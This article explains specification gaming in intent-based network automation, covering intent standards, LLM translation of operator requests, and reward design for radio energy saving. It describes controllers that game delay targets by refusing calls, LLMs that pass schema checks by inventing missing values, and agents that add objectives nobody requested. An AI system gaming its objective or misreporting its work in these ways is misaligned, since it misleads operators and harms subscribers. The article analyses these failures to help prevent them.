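# Specification gaming in closed-loop, intent-based network automation

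## What an intent is and how a closed loop acts on it

In intent-based networking, the operators of a telecom, office or cloud network state the result they want, and software works out the steps. The software turns this intent into measurable targets, changes the network's settings, measures what happens and then changes the settings again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the software uses the measurements to choose its next action without waiting for a person. Any such system can fail through specification gaming, in which the software meets the target as written but not its purpose. Machine-learning researchers also call this reward hacking.

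Specification gaming is relevant to intent-based automation because an intent leaves the system to choose how to meet it. An operator who sets each value by hand may choose badly, but the network will not apply a setting that nobody thought of. A closed loop can find and apply such settings, which is partly why operators want one.

### Intents, policies, service models and configurations

*Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines an intent as the goals a network should meet and the outcomes it should deliver, declared without specifying how to achieve them. The document is number 9315 in the Request for Comments (RFC) series, which the internet's technical bodies use for their publications. It records the consensus of a research group and is not a standard, but its vocabulary is convenient and fairly precise. The "user" who states an intent is an operator or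 administrator, never a subscriber, so subscribers' interests enter the loop only to the extent that the operator includes them in the intent.

One of the RFC's example intents is to keep traffic that starts in one region out of a second region, unless its destination is there. This specifies the result but not the route. Another is to maximise use of the network's capacity, even if that increases delay and data loss, unless service levels have fallen 20% or more below their historical mean. This second intent is already structured as an optimisation problem, with a quantity to maximise and a constraint.

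A policy is a rule that ties an action to an event and a set of conditions. The RFC's example is sending an alert when the load on an interface passes a threshold. Whoever writes the rule has to foresee the situation and choose the response. Szilágyi (2021) points out in *I2BN*, a paper from Nokia Bell Labs, that engineers running a network this way write a great many rules, each a fragment of a plan, and no part of the network holds the overall goal the rules are meant to serve.

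A service model describes one service that a customer receives, such as home internet access or a virtual private network (VPN, a private connection over shared lines), including its parameters and the resources it needs. A request for a VPN with a tunnel from A to B over path P belongs at this level because it names the path. Engineers still have to write the logic that builds the service and keeps it working. Device configuration, such as giving a particular interface its IP address, is below all of these levels.

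Some intents are deliberately imprecise. The RFC includes a request to collect diagnostic data whenever delay on a path fluctuates significantly, with no figure for "significantly" and no list of the data to collect. Clemm and colleagues treat this imprecision as part of what makes the request more than a simple rule. Because the operator gives no figure, something else has to supply it.

People often fill such gaps for each other. According to Szilágyi, a colleague can act on an incomplete request because the two share a history and a setting, the colleague can ask questions along the way, and people can usually tell when they know too little to decide. In place of these, a network needs detailed and timely measurements, a stock of possible actions, and a way to predict and rank the actions' effects. It also needs a way to work out what the request means in the present situation, and Szilágyi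 found that existing proposals mostly lacked this outside narrow uses.

### One request through the loop

A mobile network reaches phones through base stations, the radio equipment on masts and rooftops. Each base station serves one or more cells, the areas within which phones connect to a particular set of its antennas. Together, the base stations and cells make up the radio access network (RAN). Behind them, software in data centres carries the traffic onward. A cloud platform can start or stop copies of that software as the load changes, which is called autoscaling. A controller is a program that monitors many devices and sends them their settings. A network slice is a share of the common equipment that the operator reserves for one kind of traffic, with its own guarantees. A key performance indicator (KPI) is a measured quantity, such as delay or the share of calls that drop, and a service-level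 target is the value that the KPI has to reach.

Suppose an operator's request reads: keep video calls clear around the stadium on match nights.

Clemm and colleagues divide what follows into fulfilment, which carries the request into the network, and assurance, which checks that the network complies. Fulfilment begins with taking in the request. They expect this to be a dialogue in which the system asks for what it cannot deduce and explains the trade-offs. For the stadium, it might ask which nights count and whether other customers nearby may lose some speed. They call this "one touch but not one shot", meaning that the operator starts the process once but may need several rounds to reach a usable statement.

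The software then translates the intent, turning "around the stadium" into a list of twelve cells and "match nights" into hours on a calendar. "Clear" becomes a service-level target that 95% of the data packets in video calls must arrive within 100 milliseconds. The software also works out a course of action, such as a slice for video calls and extra copies of the traffic-handling software in the nearest data centre. Several plans could meet the target, and the RFC allows for algorithms that learn over time which of them works best.

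Orchestration means carrying out the plan in a sensible order. The controller starts the extra software, sets up the slice and sends new settings to the base stations.

When the crowd arrives, assurance begins. Monitoring collects the delay of video-call packets, the load on each cell and any other data the equipment reports. Compliance assessment compares these readings with the target. At twenty to eight only 91% of packets arrive in time, so the network is out of compliance. This step also checks whether the software's earlier actions had the predicted effect, and looks for intent drift, a gradual move away from compliance.

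The controller then tries to correct the problem by giving the slice a larger share of the radio capacity or moving some phones to neighbouring cells, and starts measuring again. If no action it is allowed to take would work, it should alert the operator and supply enough information for a decision. Finally, the software reports on the request. Operators have little use for raw counters from twelve cells, so it condenses them into a statement about what was requested, for instance that video calls met their target for 96% of the match.

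Clemm and colleagues identify two loops in this sequence. The inner loop runs from planning through configuration and measurement back to planning, without human involvement. The outer loop includes the operator, who reads the report and may revise the request. The inner loop can run many times in an evening before the operator reads the report, which may not happen until the next morning.

Between those two moments, the target stands in for everything the operator meant. The network is assessed against it, and the RFC suggests feeding the results back to the learning algorithms so they can improve. The report to the operator draws on the same figures. If the target leaves out something that matters, the software learns without it and the report is likely to omit it too, unless a separate measurement captures it. The RFC's security section touches on this danger, warning that high automation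 combined with ambiguous intent statements can amplify errors. It recommends ways to contain those errors and return the network to an earlier safe state.

### How far operators have taken it

Few operators run such loops across a whole network. TM Forum, an industry association, grades autonomy from Level 0, manual operation, to Level 5, full autonomy. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, which covers the association's March 2026 report, says that 21% of respondents in a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. The same article cites an Accenture study that placed 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, and adds that TM Forum considers its own grading tool too subjective, so neither figure deserves much weight. Operators are automating one domain at a time. TeleSemana's *TM Forum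 otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026) reports that TM Forum granted more than 35 validations at one event in November 2026. A Level 4 validation typically covers a single task, as in the Malaysian case that Tanner describes in *DNB and Ericsson expand Level 4 autonomy to RAN fault management*. Some loops already act at scale. T-Mobile's technology chief said that its autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026. AI agents, though, still mostly analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, and Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, describes execution without human intervention as the longer-term ambition. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* lists reluctance to give automated systems real-time control as one of the obstacles to fully hands-off operation.

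### Specification gaming and the failures it resembles

The match-night request can fail while every figure in the morning report looks good. Suppose the controller may also set how many connections each cell accepts, a limit that protects busy cells from overload. When the controller lowers the limit, a larger share of packets arrives within 100 milliseconds because each connected phone gets more of the cell's capacity. The controller therefore lowers the limit again. By half-time, 97% of packets arrive in time, but half the crowd cannot start a call. The delay figure omits refused calls because it covers only calls in progress.

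This is specification gaming, because the software has met the objective as written but failed its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 cases from across machine learning, describes the same pattern as satisfying the letter of a task without solving it as its designers wanted. Its example is a household robot whose owner wants everything back where it belongs. The robot is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, so it may put things in the wrong cupboards.

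The stadium case requires no cunning, although the word "gaming" suggests it. A search that tries settings and keeps the ones that improve a number will find the connection limit if that limit is among the settings it may try. It can do this without modeling what the operator wanted or trying to evade it.

One of the RFC's examples could allow something similar. In it, the operator accepts worse service in exchange for higher utilisation, as long as service has not fallen 20% below its historical mean. If the software computes that mean over a rolling window, it can hold service 19% below the mean until the poor readings fill the window and lower the mean, then do the same again. After two such rounds, service is about 34% below where it started, although no reading has broken the limit. Clemm and colleagues use the example to show what an intent looks like and don't specify how to calculate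 the mean, so this is a possible reading of the request, not a flaw they report.

Engineers can easily mistake other failures for gaming, and the remedies differ.

An optimiser may simply fall short of its objective. On match night the search might settle on a division of radio capacity that gets 88% of packets through in time, although another permitted division would have reached 96%. The report shows the low score, and a better algorithm or more computing time would help. With gaming the score is high, and a stronger optimiser may well make the problem worse because it is more likely to find the connection limit and push it further. Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that greater capability in large AI models has not removed such failures and can intensify them.

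A software bug occurs when code departs from its own design. If the controller mishandles the change to summer time and sets up the slice an hour late, the first hour of the match goes badly even though the target and the plan were right. Nothing in the loop was working towards that result. Bugs and gaming can combine. Suppose a bug in the simulator that scores candidate settings makes it count a lost packet as one that arrived instantly. If an optimiser then settles on settings that lose many packets because they score best, that is gaming, and repairing the simulator removes this particular opportunity for it. Dharna and colleagues draw a related distinction between exploiting a poorly chosen reward and breaking the intended limits of the training environment, and they acknowledge that their categories overlap.

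A translation error, in which the formal objective is not what the operator asked for, is the hardest of these to distinguish from gaming. For example, the software might translate "video calls" as video streaming and set a target for download speed. The network could meet that target simply by adding capacity, and the calls would still stutter, because they also depend on upload speed and short delays. In the gaming case, meeting the delay target by adding capacity would have given the operator what the request was for.

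The distinction is blurry because, after the match, anyone can say that a correct translation would have included a ceiling on refused calls, and hindsight allows a similar claim about almost any case of specification gaming. In practice, the two differ in how the objective looks beforehand. An operator reviewing the targets would have rejected the one for download speed but probably accepted the one for delay.

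## Translating an operator's request into machine-readable targets

Translation turned the match-night request into a list of cells, some hours on a calendar and a delay target. Standards bodies have defined forms for these entries, and engineers increasingly use language models to fill them in. When the request omits a detail, the translator has to guess or leave a field blank, and a blank field often takes a default value that the operator has never seen.

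### The 3GPP model

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, began its work on intents in June 2018 and first released its specification, TS 28.312, in June 2022 (3GPP, 2024). ETSI, the European standards institute that republishes 3GPP's documents, issued version 19.5.0, from April 2026, as *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026).

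In this model, an intent contains one or more expectations. An expectation names an object, such as a network slice or the radio service in an area, and lists the targets the object should meet. The main parts of a target are the name of a quantity, a condition and a value. One of ETSI's examples is user throughput (the data rate a user gets) greater than 2 megabits per second.

A context has the same three parts but states when or where a target applies. ETSI describes an operator who wants fewer than 2% of radio links to fail when the load is above 50%. If the translation treats the load figure as a second target, the system may try to keep failures below 2% and the load above 50%. It could then add load to quiet cells, although the operator did not ask for a higher load.

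Before changing anything, the system can run a feasibility check of whether it can meet the intent and whether the intent conflicts with others. If the check fails, the system gives the operator a reason and recommends changes. The specification allows only two reasons, an invalid expression and a conflict with another intent. A valid, achievable intent will pass even if it misstates what the operator wanted.

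Once the intent is in force, the system sends fulfilment reports, which give the intent's status and can add a status and a measured value for each target. In this specification, "compliant" means that an intent has passed the feasibility check, whereas Clemm and colleagues use the word for a network that is meeting its intent. ETSI describes the fulfilment status as the system's own assessment and notes that the operator may judge the result differently. The operator can also ask which base stations the system changed, but the vendor decides what the answer looks like.

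### The TM Forum model

TM Forum has a parallel model. Its TMF921 interface carries intents and reports between the software that owns an intent and the software that handles it, according to *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on automated decisions in networks. The messages use the TM Forum Intent Ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules for combining its terms. Under TM Forum's *Intent Common Model v3.6.0 (TR290)*, approved in August 2024, every intent manager has to support at least one version of the core terms. The 3GPP specification of April 2026 still refers to version 3.6.0.

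*TIO-SHACL* (Martins, Mokrushin and Orlic, 2026) expresses an intent for a video service in this vocabulary. One expectation is that the network delivers the service, another is that throughput is at least 320 kilobits per second, and a logical operator requires both to hold. The throughput condition uses only the most recent reading, so a service that stalled for much of the past hour still satisfies it if that reading is high enough.

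The ontology had no formal way to reject a flawed intent before a system accepted it, so Martins and colleagues at Ericsson built a checker. It catches errors such as a throughput term that nobody has declared as a measured quantity, or an intent with no condition a system could evaluate. They developed it against 133 test intents, 67 valid and 66 invalid. Most of its rules concern types and structure. An operator who types 320 instead of 3,200 gets no warning, because both are well-formed quantities.

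### The match-night request, field by field

3GPP's specification includes a ready-made expectation for radio services that suits the match-night request. The table lists the specification's field names with plausible entries for the stadium.

| Field | Entry for match night | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| expectationVerb | Ensure | What the system may sacrifice to do so |
| objectType | Radio service | Faults outside the radio network, such as an overloaded calling app |
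| cellContext | The twelve cells around the stadium | Neighbouring cells that may have to take displaced phones |
| serviceTypeContext | Mobile broadband | The difference between a video call and a download |
| uEGroupContext | Phones on the video-call slice | Callers whose phones or apps do not use the slice |
| dLLatencyTarget (delay to the phone) | Less than 100 ms | Refused calls, dropped calls and blurred pictures |
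| uLLatencyTarget (delay from the phone) | Less than 100 ms | Packets that never arrive and so have no delay |
| dLThptPerUETarget and uLThptPerUETarget (data rate per phone) | Blank | How sharp the picture should be |
| numberofUEsTarget (number of phones) | Blank | How many people should be able to call at once |
| schedulingTimeContext | Match nights, 18:00 to 23:00 | Extra time, postponed matches and crowds that stay late |

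A target has three main parts, with no separate field for the requirement that 95% of packets arrive in time, so that requirement probably has to go into the definition of the measured quantity. Whoever writes that definition also decides whether a lost packet counts as late or is left out of the count.

The blank entry for the number of phones matters most here because a target for it would probably have exposed the refused connections in the gaming example. The specification has a field for this target, but it is optional, an expectation needs only one target, and the operator asked for clear calls without saying how many. A translator would have to guess a number, and can follow the request as written by leaving the field blank.

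This expectation has no field for some of the other omissions, including picture quality and the effect on neighbouring cells. The operator could write a second expectation for the neighbours, or someone could extend the interface, which 3GPP describes as simple and open to extensions, but either remedy requires someone to think of the problem first.

### How language models do the translation

Earlier translation software used hand-written language rules, which worked poorly because people phrase requests in many ways. *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026) describes how to use a language model instead.

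Software inserts the operator's request and some worked examples into a prompt template. The model returns a structured document, for instance in JSON, a common text format with named fields. A program then checks that the document has valid syntax and matches a schema, which lists the required fields and what they may contain. If the document fails, the program sends the model a correction prompt, and this repeats until the output passes.

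The software then extracts the scope, constraints and priority from the document and looks for conflicts with policies already in force, again with a language model's help. For the match-night request, it might find an existing intent that switches off some of the same cells after ten o'clock to save energy. The software tries to resolve the conflict and refers it to the operator if it can't. An adapter then turns the policy into settings for a particular controller, and a check confirms that the controller has applied them.

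The correction step deals only with form. If the schema requires a delay value and the operator gave none, the model can pass the check by making one up. The resulting document looks the same as one in which the operator chose the value, unless the software records where each value came from.

Hossain and Aljoby warn that a model may produce security policies that permit too much, and such a policy can still be well formed. They leave open how much anyone can guarantee before deployment, but give valid syntax and consistency with existing intents as examples of properties that software might verify in advance. Other properties need evidence from the running network.

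Their earlier system, NetIntent (2025), covers the whole sequence for software-defined networks, in which a central controller sets the rules that switches follow. They used its benchmark to compare 33 open models on translating requests into rules for two widely used controllers, OpenDaylight and ONOS, and on spotting conflicts between rules. Performance varied widely. According to *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026), the main lesson was that prompt design mattered more than model size.

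*Towards End-to-End Network Intent Management with Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar results from a comparison of Gemini 1.5 Pro, ChatGPT-4 and four open models from the Llama and Mistral families. Better prompts improved the results substantially, and the open models matched or beat the closed ones. All six models are now several generations old, so current ones would probably do better. Language models have done worse on harder tasks. For example, Chauhan and Pendyala cite a system that used them to write scripts for setting up network software on OpenStack, a cloud platform, with a peak accuracy of 62.3%.

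### What the scores measure

A translation benchmark usually scores a model by comparing its output with a reference translation prepared by researchers. For a request to block traffic from one address to another, agreement with the reference is a good guide to whether the translation is correct, because the request already contains nearly everything the rule needs. For "keep video calls clear", the reference is only one person's reading of the request. Suppose it sets a delay target but no minimum number of phones. A model that does the same gets full marks, while a model that adds a minimum may lose some, even though its version would have protected the crowd. The score reflects the operator's purpose only as far as the reference does.

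Li and colleagues distinguish the format of an answer from its correctness for the task, and both from the outcome in the network. A well-formed answer can still exceed a shared quota or rest on contradictory measurements, and sometimes the correct answer is to refuse. In their tests, good performance on one task did not always carry over to another. A decision engine asked for a new option in 45 of 48 cases when no available option was suitable, but in a routing task it referred only 4 of 120 infeasible routes for further attention.

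Measuring outcomes is better than comparing documents, but its value still depends on which outcomes the researchers measure. Chauhan and Pendyala put language models in charge of a load balancer, a program that spreads incoming requests over several servers. They prompted the model to eliminate 5xx errors, which a server returns when it fails to handle a request. About a third of the servers were faulty throughout and failed 5% of the time. Every ten seconds the model read each server's error rate and load, and could then reduce a server's share of the traffic or take that server out of use.

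Across 224 runs with 15 open models, those with more than about 3 billion active parameters, a rough measure of model size, cut the errors that users saw by about 88% compared with leaving the load balancer alone. Some smaller models did worse than no intervention. But the larger models' gains came with slower responses: the remaining servers had to carry more traffic, so the slowest responses took 2.6 to 2.8 times as long.

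The instruction to eliminate errors did not mention delay, and Chauhan and Pendyala withheld users' delay measurements from the models. They kept those measurements for their own evaluation, which is how they discovered that delay had increased. An operator who cared only about errors might accept the added delay, but one running video calls probably would not. Both could give the same instruction, so the two cases could not be distinguished by testing how faithfully a model translated it.

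### How blank fields get their values

3GPP's specification gives many fields a default value, and several defaults could surprise an operator. An intent's priority runs from 1, the highest, to 100, and the default is 1. If every operator leaves it blank, every intent has top priority and the field can't be used to settle conflicts. A separate preference weight defaults to 0, which marks a target as optional, so an intent can have the highest priority while all its targets are optional. The default condition is "is equal to", so a delay target of 100 milliseconds with no condition specifies a delay of exactly 100 milliseconds.

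Other defaults affect whether the operator learns of an omission. ETSI gives the example of a request to cut energy use by 20% with no other constraints. One way to do this reduces coverage, and another reduces the number of users. The specification lets a system infer the operator's likely but unstated expectations from evidence such as earlier intents, and send them back for the operator to consider. The system can also list the alternatives and ask which the operator prefers. By default, however, this inference is off and the system fulfils the intent without negotiation. Some vendors' systems may not offer the inference at all.

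Two incidents at Google show how much damage such gaps can do. In both, a program interpreted an empty value in a way nobody intended, though neither involved an intent-based network or a language model.

The first incident affected UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Google Cloud (2024) describes it in *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers*. In 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud (a group of servers reserved for one customer) for the fund and left one parameter blank. The staff did not know that the tool would then default to a fixed one-year term. When the year ended in 2024, the system deleted the private cloud. UniSuper received no warning, because Google's systems sent deletion notices only when a customer had requested the deletion. Recovery took several days and relied partly on backups that the deletion had not touched.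 Google then retired the tool and checked its other private clouds for the same fault.

The second example comes from *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), Google's book on running large services. Google kept racks of machines in other companies' data centres, and an automated process wiped the disks before a rack left service. Once, the process failed after it had already wiped a rack, and engineers restarted it from the beginning to find the fault. The software correctly found that no machines in the rack still needed wiping and passed an empty list to the next step. That step treated an empty list as "everything" and within minutes wiped nearly all of Google's machines in such facilities.

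Google's own data centres took over the traffic, so users noticed little beyond slightly slower responses, but reinstalling the machines took most of two days. Engineers later added more safety checks and limited how fast the process could work. The convention that caused the trouble is common. 3GPP's specification uses it for reports, where an operator who lists no targets gets a report on all of them, which is harmless because the worst result is a long report.

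Both incidents were translation failures rather than specification gaming, because no optimiser was searching for a better score. Better defaults, or a refusal to act on an empty value, would have prevented both, but gaming can occur even when the operator chose every value in the intent.

A closed loop starts from the same kind of record as the processes in these incidents and relies on it in the same way. Google's disk-wiping process included a separate check that each wipe had succeeded, which could confirm that a disk was empty but not that the machine belonged on the list. Similarly, a loop that measures the network against a wrongly filled field will report success when it reaches the wrong value.

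## Turning targets into an optimisation problem: the case of radio energy saving

After translation, an optimiser still needs a formal objective, which is a quantity to raise or lower, with any constraints. *Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which an optimiser agent receives the translated intent and writes it as a function to minimise, such as energy cost or delay, subject to constraints. The same intent can usually be written as more than one objective, and the choice affects what the network does.

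An operator might state the intent "save energy by switching off cells without hurting users". Operators have good reason to want this. *EExApp* (Lu, Yan and Zeng, 2026) cites a projection that the world's 5G radio networks will use more than 131 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Cells overlap, so at quiet times one can often serve its neighbour's phones. Energy is a physical quantity, but to quantify "hurting users", someone has to pick a KPI for it and decide how much of that KPI to give up for a given saving.

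### Three ways to write the same intent

Suppose a controller can choose among three plans for tonight.

| Plan | Energy used | Users below a minimum data rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cells on | 100 units | 0% |
| Two cells off | 85 units | 2% |
| Four cells off | 70 units | 12% |

A weighted sum multiplies each KPI by a weight and adds the results. Here the controller could minimise energy plus w times the percentage of users below the minimum. With w = 1 the plans score 100, 87 and 82, so the controller switches off four cells. With w = 2 they score 100, 89 and 94, so it switches off two. With w = 10 it leaves all the cells on. The intent gives no reason to prefer one value of w to another.

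A hard constraint sets a limit instead. If at most 5% of users may fall below the minimum, the permitted plan that uses the least energy is to switch off two cells. Nobody has to decide how many users a unit of energy is worth, but the method does not reward results better than the limit, and it gives no answer when no plan meets the limit.

The remaining approach handles the constraint with the same formula as the weighted sum, but the software adjusts the weight, which engineers usually write as λ (lambda), while it runs. The designer sets the share of users who may fall below the minimum, say 5%. If λ starts at 1, the controller switches off four cells and leaves 12% of users below the minimum, so λ rises. Above 1.5, switching off two cells becomes the better plan. That leaves only 2% below the minimum, so λ falls again, and the controller may alternate between the two plans.

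Many recent systems use reinforcement learning to find their plans. A controller tries actions, usually in a simulated network, and receives a numerical reward after each one. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward.

### A weighted sum with seven cells

Open RAN is a way of building radio networks with open interfaces between the parts, so that separate programs can control the base stations. *Design and Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Saving* (Bordin, Lacava and colleagues, 2025) describes an energy-saving controller for such a network, tested in simulation. Every 100 milliseconds, the controller reads 85 measurements and decides whether each of seven cells should be on or off, which gives it 2⁷ = 128 possible actions. The simulated area contains 63 phones moving at 2 to 4 metres per second.

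In simplified form, the reward is:

reward = w₁ × throughput − w₂ × (energy + number of active cells) − w₃ × lost radio links − w₄ × switching cost

Throughput is the amount of data the cells deliver. A radio link counts as lost when a phone's signal is too weak compared with interference and noise. The switching cost discourages the controller from turning cells on and off rapidly. It is 0.9 for a cell that has been active for 100 milliseconds and falls to about 0.35 after one second.

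Bordin and colleagues trained six controllers on data from about 3,000 short simulations, using different weights and two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. The table compares five of them with a baseline that leaves every cell on. The figures for PPO-1 were calculated from its reported margins over two simpler switching rules, and the limits given for the DQN controller come from similar comparisons.

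| Controller | w₁ (throughput) | w₂ (energy) | w₃ (lost links) | w₄ (switching) | Energy saved | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-1 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.10 | about 5.5% | about 20% |
| PPO-5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 13.6% | 34% |
| PPO-4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 19.3% | 46.2% |
| PPO-2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| DQN | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | more than 4.3% | less than 23.5% |

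Among the PPO controllers, shifting weight from throughput to energy saved more energy and reduced throughput further, as expected, but the size of the effect is harder to predict. PPO-1 and PPO-5 have almost the same energy weight, yet PPO-5 saved more than twice as much energy. PPO-2 weights throughput and energy equally, yet it cut throughput by more than half to save a quarter of the energy. One likely reason is that the software applies the weights to rescaled quantities rather than to percentages. It rescales the quantities according to how they are distributed in the training data, so a modest change in energy can count for as much as a large change in throughput.

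DQN and PPO-2 use the same reward weights and rescaling, but DQN behaved far more cautiously. The published comparison covers throughput, energy, lost links and switching cost but not total reward, so it doesn't show which agent scored higher on their shared objective. If PPO-2 scored higher, it optimised that objective better while serving users worse.

Even PPO-1 reduced throughput by a fifth, which is hard to reconcile with Bordin and colleagues' description of the effect on user experience as minimal. But total throughput is only a rough measure of harm. Half the phones in the simulation needed less than 1 megabit per second on average, while the heavy users wanted about 20, so large downloads could have accounted for much of the loss.

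The energy term also has a weakness, because it multiplies the number of data packets a cell sends by the cell's transmit power. A cell that sends fewer packets therefore appears to save energy even if it stays on and draws nearly as much electricity as before. The reward's separate term for active cells partly compensates for this, but the reported savings use the packet-based measure.

### A limit on lost throughput

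*PPO-EPO* (Ntassah, Dell'Aera and Granelli, 2025) combines a weighted sum with hard constraints. Its controller decides which of 12 radio units to shut down in a simulated network modelled on one in Turin. The sum gives power savings a weight of 0.6 and changes in throughput a weight of 0.4. One constraint requires average throughput after a shutdown to be at least δ times its earlier value, where δ lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a shutdown could reduce average throughput by up to a tenth, and some users could lose much more.

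When Ntassah and colleagues ran the trained controller on data from a network tester at Telecom Italia, some of its decisions reduced throughput. They point out that the constraint allowed for this and that their weights favoured saving energy. In that sense the controller did what the specification permitted, so any objection to the result is an objection to δ or to the weights.

As published, their formula for power savings compares the average power per cell before a shutdown with the average per remaining cell afterwards, instead of comparing totals. Suppose eleven cells draw 100 watts each and a twelfth, nearly idle, draws 40. Switching off the twelfth cell cuts the total from 1,140 to 1,100 watts, but the average rises from 95 to 100, so the formula records a loss. An optimiser that followed the formula closely could therefore leave idle cells on, although the goal was to shut down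 underused cells.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Ge, Topal and colleagues (2026), in *EARL*, put a moving price on poor service. They simulate a "cell-free" network, in which many small radio units serve each phone together, so the controller switches off individual antennas instead of whole cells. There are 16 radio units with 8 antennas each, 128 in all. Each user should get a minimum spectral efficiency, meaning data rate per unit of radio spectrum. The reward is:

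reward = −(active antennas ÷ 128) − λ(t) × R_vio − ζ

R_vio is the share of users below the minimum, and ζ (zeta) is an extra penalty for invalid actions. The price λ changes by the rule:

λ(t+1) = max(0, λ(t) + η(R_vio − R*))

λ(t) is the current penalty weight and λ(t+1) is the next one. The rule uses an average of R_vio. R* is the share of underserved users that the designer tolerates, and η (eta) sets how fast the weight changes. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the weight from going negative, because a negative weight would reward the controller for serving users badly.

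Ge and colleagues start λ at 0.3 and set η to 0.05. They do not report R*, so this example uses 0.05. If one user in four is below the minimum, the first update raises λ to 0.3 + 0.05 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.31. If everyone then gets the minimum, the second lowers it to 0.31 + 0.05 × (0 − 0.05) = 0.3075. So λ rises while the share of users below the minimum is above R*, and falls slowly when the share is below R*.

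These small numbers determine how many antennas the controller must switch off to make up for leaving a user below the minimum. At λ = 0.31, leaving one of four users below the minimum lowers the reward by 0.31 × 0.25 = 0.0775, about as much as keeping ten antennas on. If leaving that user below the minimum lets the controller switch off eleven antennas, the reward goes up.

With λ at 0.3, switching off every antenna scores 0.3, while serving everyone with half the antennas scores 0.5. Lower scores are better, so ζ includes an extra fixed penalty of 1.0 for total shutdown. A controller could avoid that penalty by leaving a single antenna on, which would score about 0.31 if nobody gets the minimum. Updating λ would correct this. With R* at 0.05 and no users adequately served, half the antennas would become the better choice after five updates. Ge and colleagues do not report a controller that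 left only one antenna on.

After training, a separate clean-up step switches off antennas one at a time, as long as the share of underserved users does not rise. With four users and a minimum of 1.5 bits per second per hertz, the learned controller alone used 493 watts and gave users an average of 6.1 bits per second per hertz. The clean-up cut this to 234 watts and 2.9 bits per second per hertz. Ge and colleagues report savings of up to 81% compared with leaving every antenna on, although the figure is 87% in one passage. The clean-up did users no harm if the operator meant that 1.5 was all they needed, but it failed if the operator meant that they should notice no difference.

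### Letting language models set the penalties

In *Agentic AI for Intent-driven Optimization in Cell-free O-RAN* (Shokouhi and Wong, 2026), a supervisor agent running on GPT-5 turns a request in the operator's own words into this kind of objective and a set of minimum data rates. Agents running on a smaller model then adjust each user's priority weight, which affects how the network divides its signal among phones, and the penalty λ for falling short of that user's minimum. A program trained by reinforcement learning uses the penalties to decide which of 50 simulated radio units stay on.

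A monitoring agent checks users' data rates. If a user's rate falls below its target, the agent first requests a higher priority weight. If that weight is already high, it requests a higher penalty, which causes more units near the user to switch on. The penalty also grows with the size of the shortfall, whereas EARL only counts how many users are below their target.

In one example, the operator asks for energy-saving mode and a guarantee of 50 megabits per second for user 3. When units switch off, user 3's rate falls. The agents raise the priority weight, then the penalty, and the rate settles at 50. But the supervisor sets a minimum only for user 3, so the energy-saving reward has no penalty for other users losing service. The supervisor also instructs the agent that sets priorities to maximise the sum of all users' rates, which the operator did not request. A sum counts an extra megabit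 equally whoever receives it, so maximising it tends to favour phones that already have good connections. The published trace shows only user 3's rate.

In their main energy-saving test, Shokouhi and Wong gave every user a minimum of 10 megabits per second. Their system used up to 41.93% fewer active radio units than a greedy method that switches on units one by one until each user has enough. When they instead raised the weights and penalties together by a simple formula, the penalties climbed before the weights had settled, and the controller switched on many unnecessary units.

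### A test with real phones

Almost all of these results come from simulations. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) warns that a policy that looks effective in a simplified simulator may become unstable when measurements arrive late or users move in ways the simulator did not include. Lu and colleagues did test EExApp on physical equipment, with one commercial radio unit and eight smartphones on a laboratory floor.

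EExApp puts the radio unit to sleep for part of every 10-millisecond frame and divides the remaining capacity among network slices. Its reward is the share of time asleep, minus penalties for phones that miss their target data rate or delay. Lu and colleagues set the size of the penalties "empirically". They also found that a few very late packets dominated the score, so they capped the delay that counts at twice the target. The cap probably made training steadier, but it also means that any delay beyond twice the target does not increase the penalty.

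Lu and colleagues ran nine scenarios, combining three traffic levels with 2, 4 or 8 slices. EExApp's reward settled after about 500 steps, compared with about 750 for a version that used one policy for both decisions. EExApp also earned more reward than Kairos, an earlier energy-saving controller, but missed service targets more often. Lu and colleagues attribute this to Kairos being more conservative about sleep, and conclude that EExApp strikes the better balance. That conclusion depends on the penalties they chose, because a large enough penalty for missed targets would give Kairos the higher reward on the same measurements. They report rewards and rates of missed targets but not the percentage of energy saved.

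### Who chooses the numbers

In these systems, the operator who states the intent chooses few of the numbers. Bordin and colleagues picked five sets of weights and left the operator to select the trained controller that suits the business. Ge and colleagues chose the starting price, how fast it changes and the penalty for total shutdown. In Shokouhi and Wong's example, a language model set the objective, which was to maximise the sum of rates.

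*ACCoRD* (2026) presents reward weights as the way an operator aligns a controller with an intent. Its controller resolves conflicts between programs that manage the same Open RAN network, and its reward covers blocked calls, lost radio links and phones that switch back and forth between cells. The study sets all three weights to 1.0 and calls this a balanced policy. Equal weights are still a judgement, because they treat a rise in blocked calls as no worse than an equal rise, after rescaling, in switching between cells, which most callers would never notice.

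Weights, thresholds, caps and tolerated shares are as much a part of the specification as the operator's sentence. In Bordin and colleagues' experiment, the same intent saved about 5% of the energy under one set of weights and 24% under another. An operator who approves only the sentence has not approved the choice of weights. Showing the operator the resulting trade-off would be more useful than showing the raw values, because few people can tell what λ = 0.31 implies. For example, the operator could be told that the controller will cut off one user in four to switch off eleven antennas.

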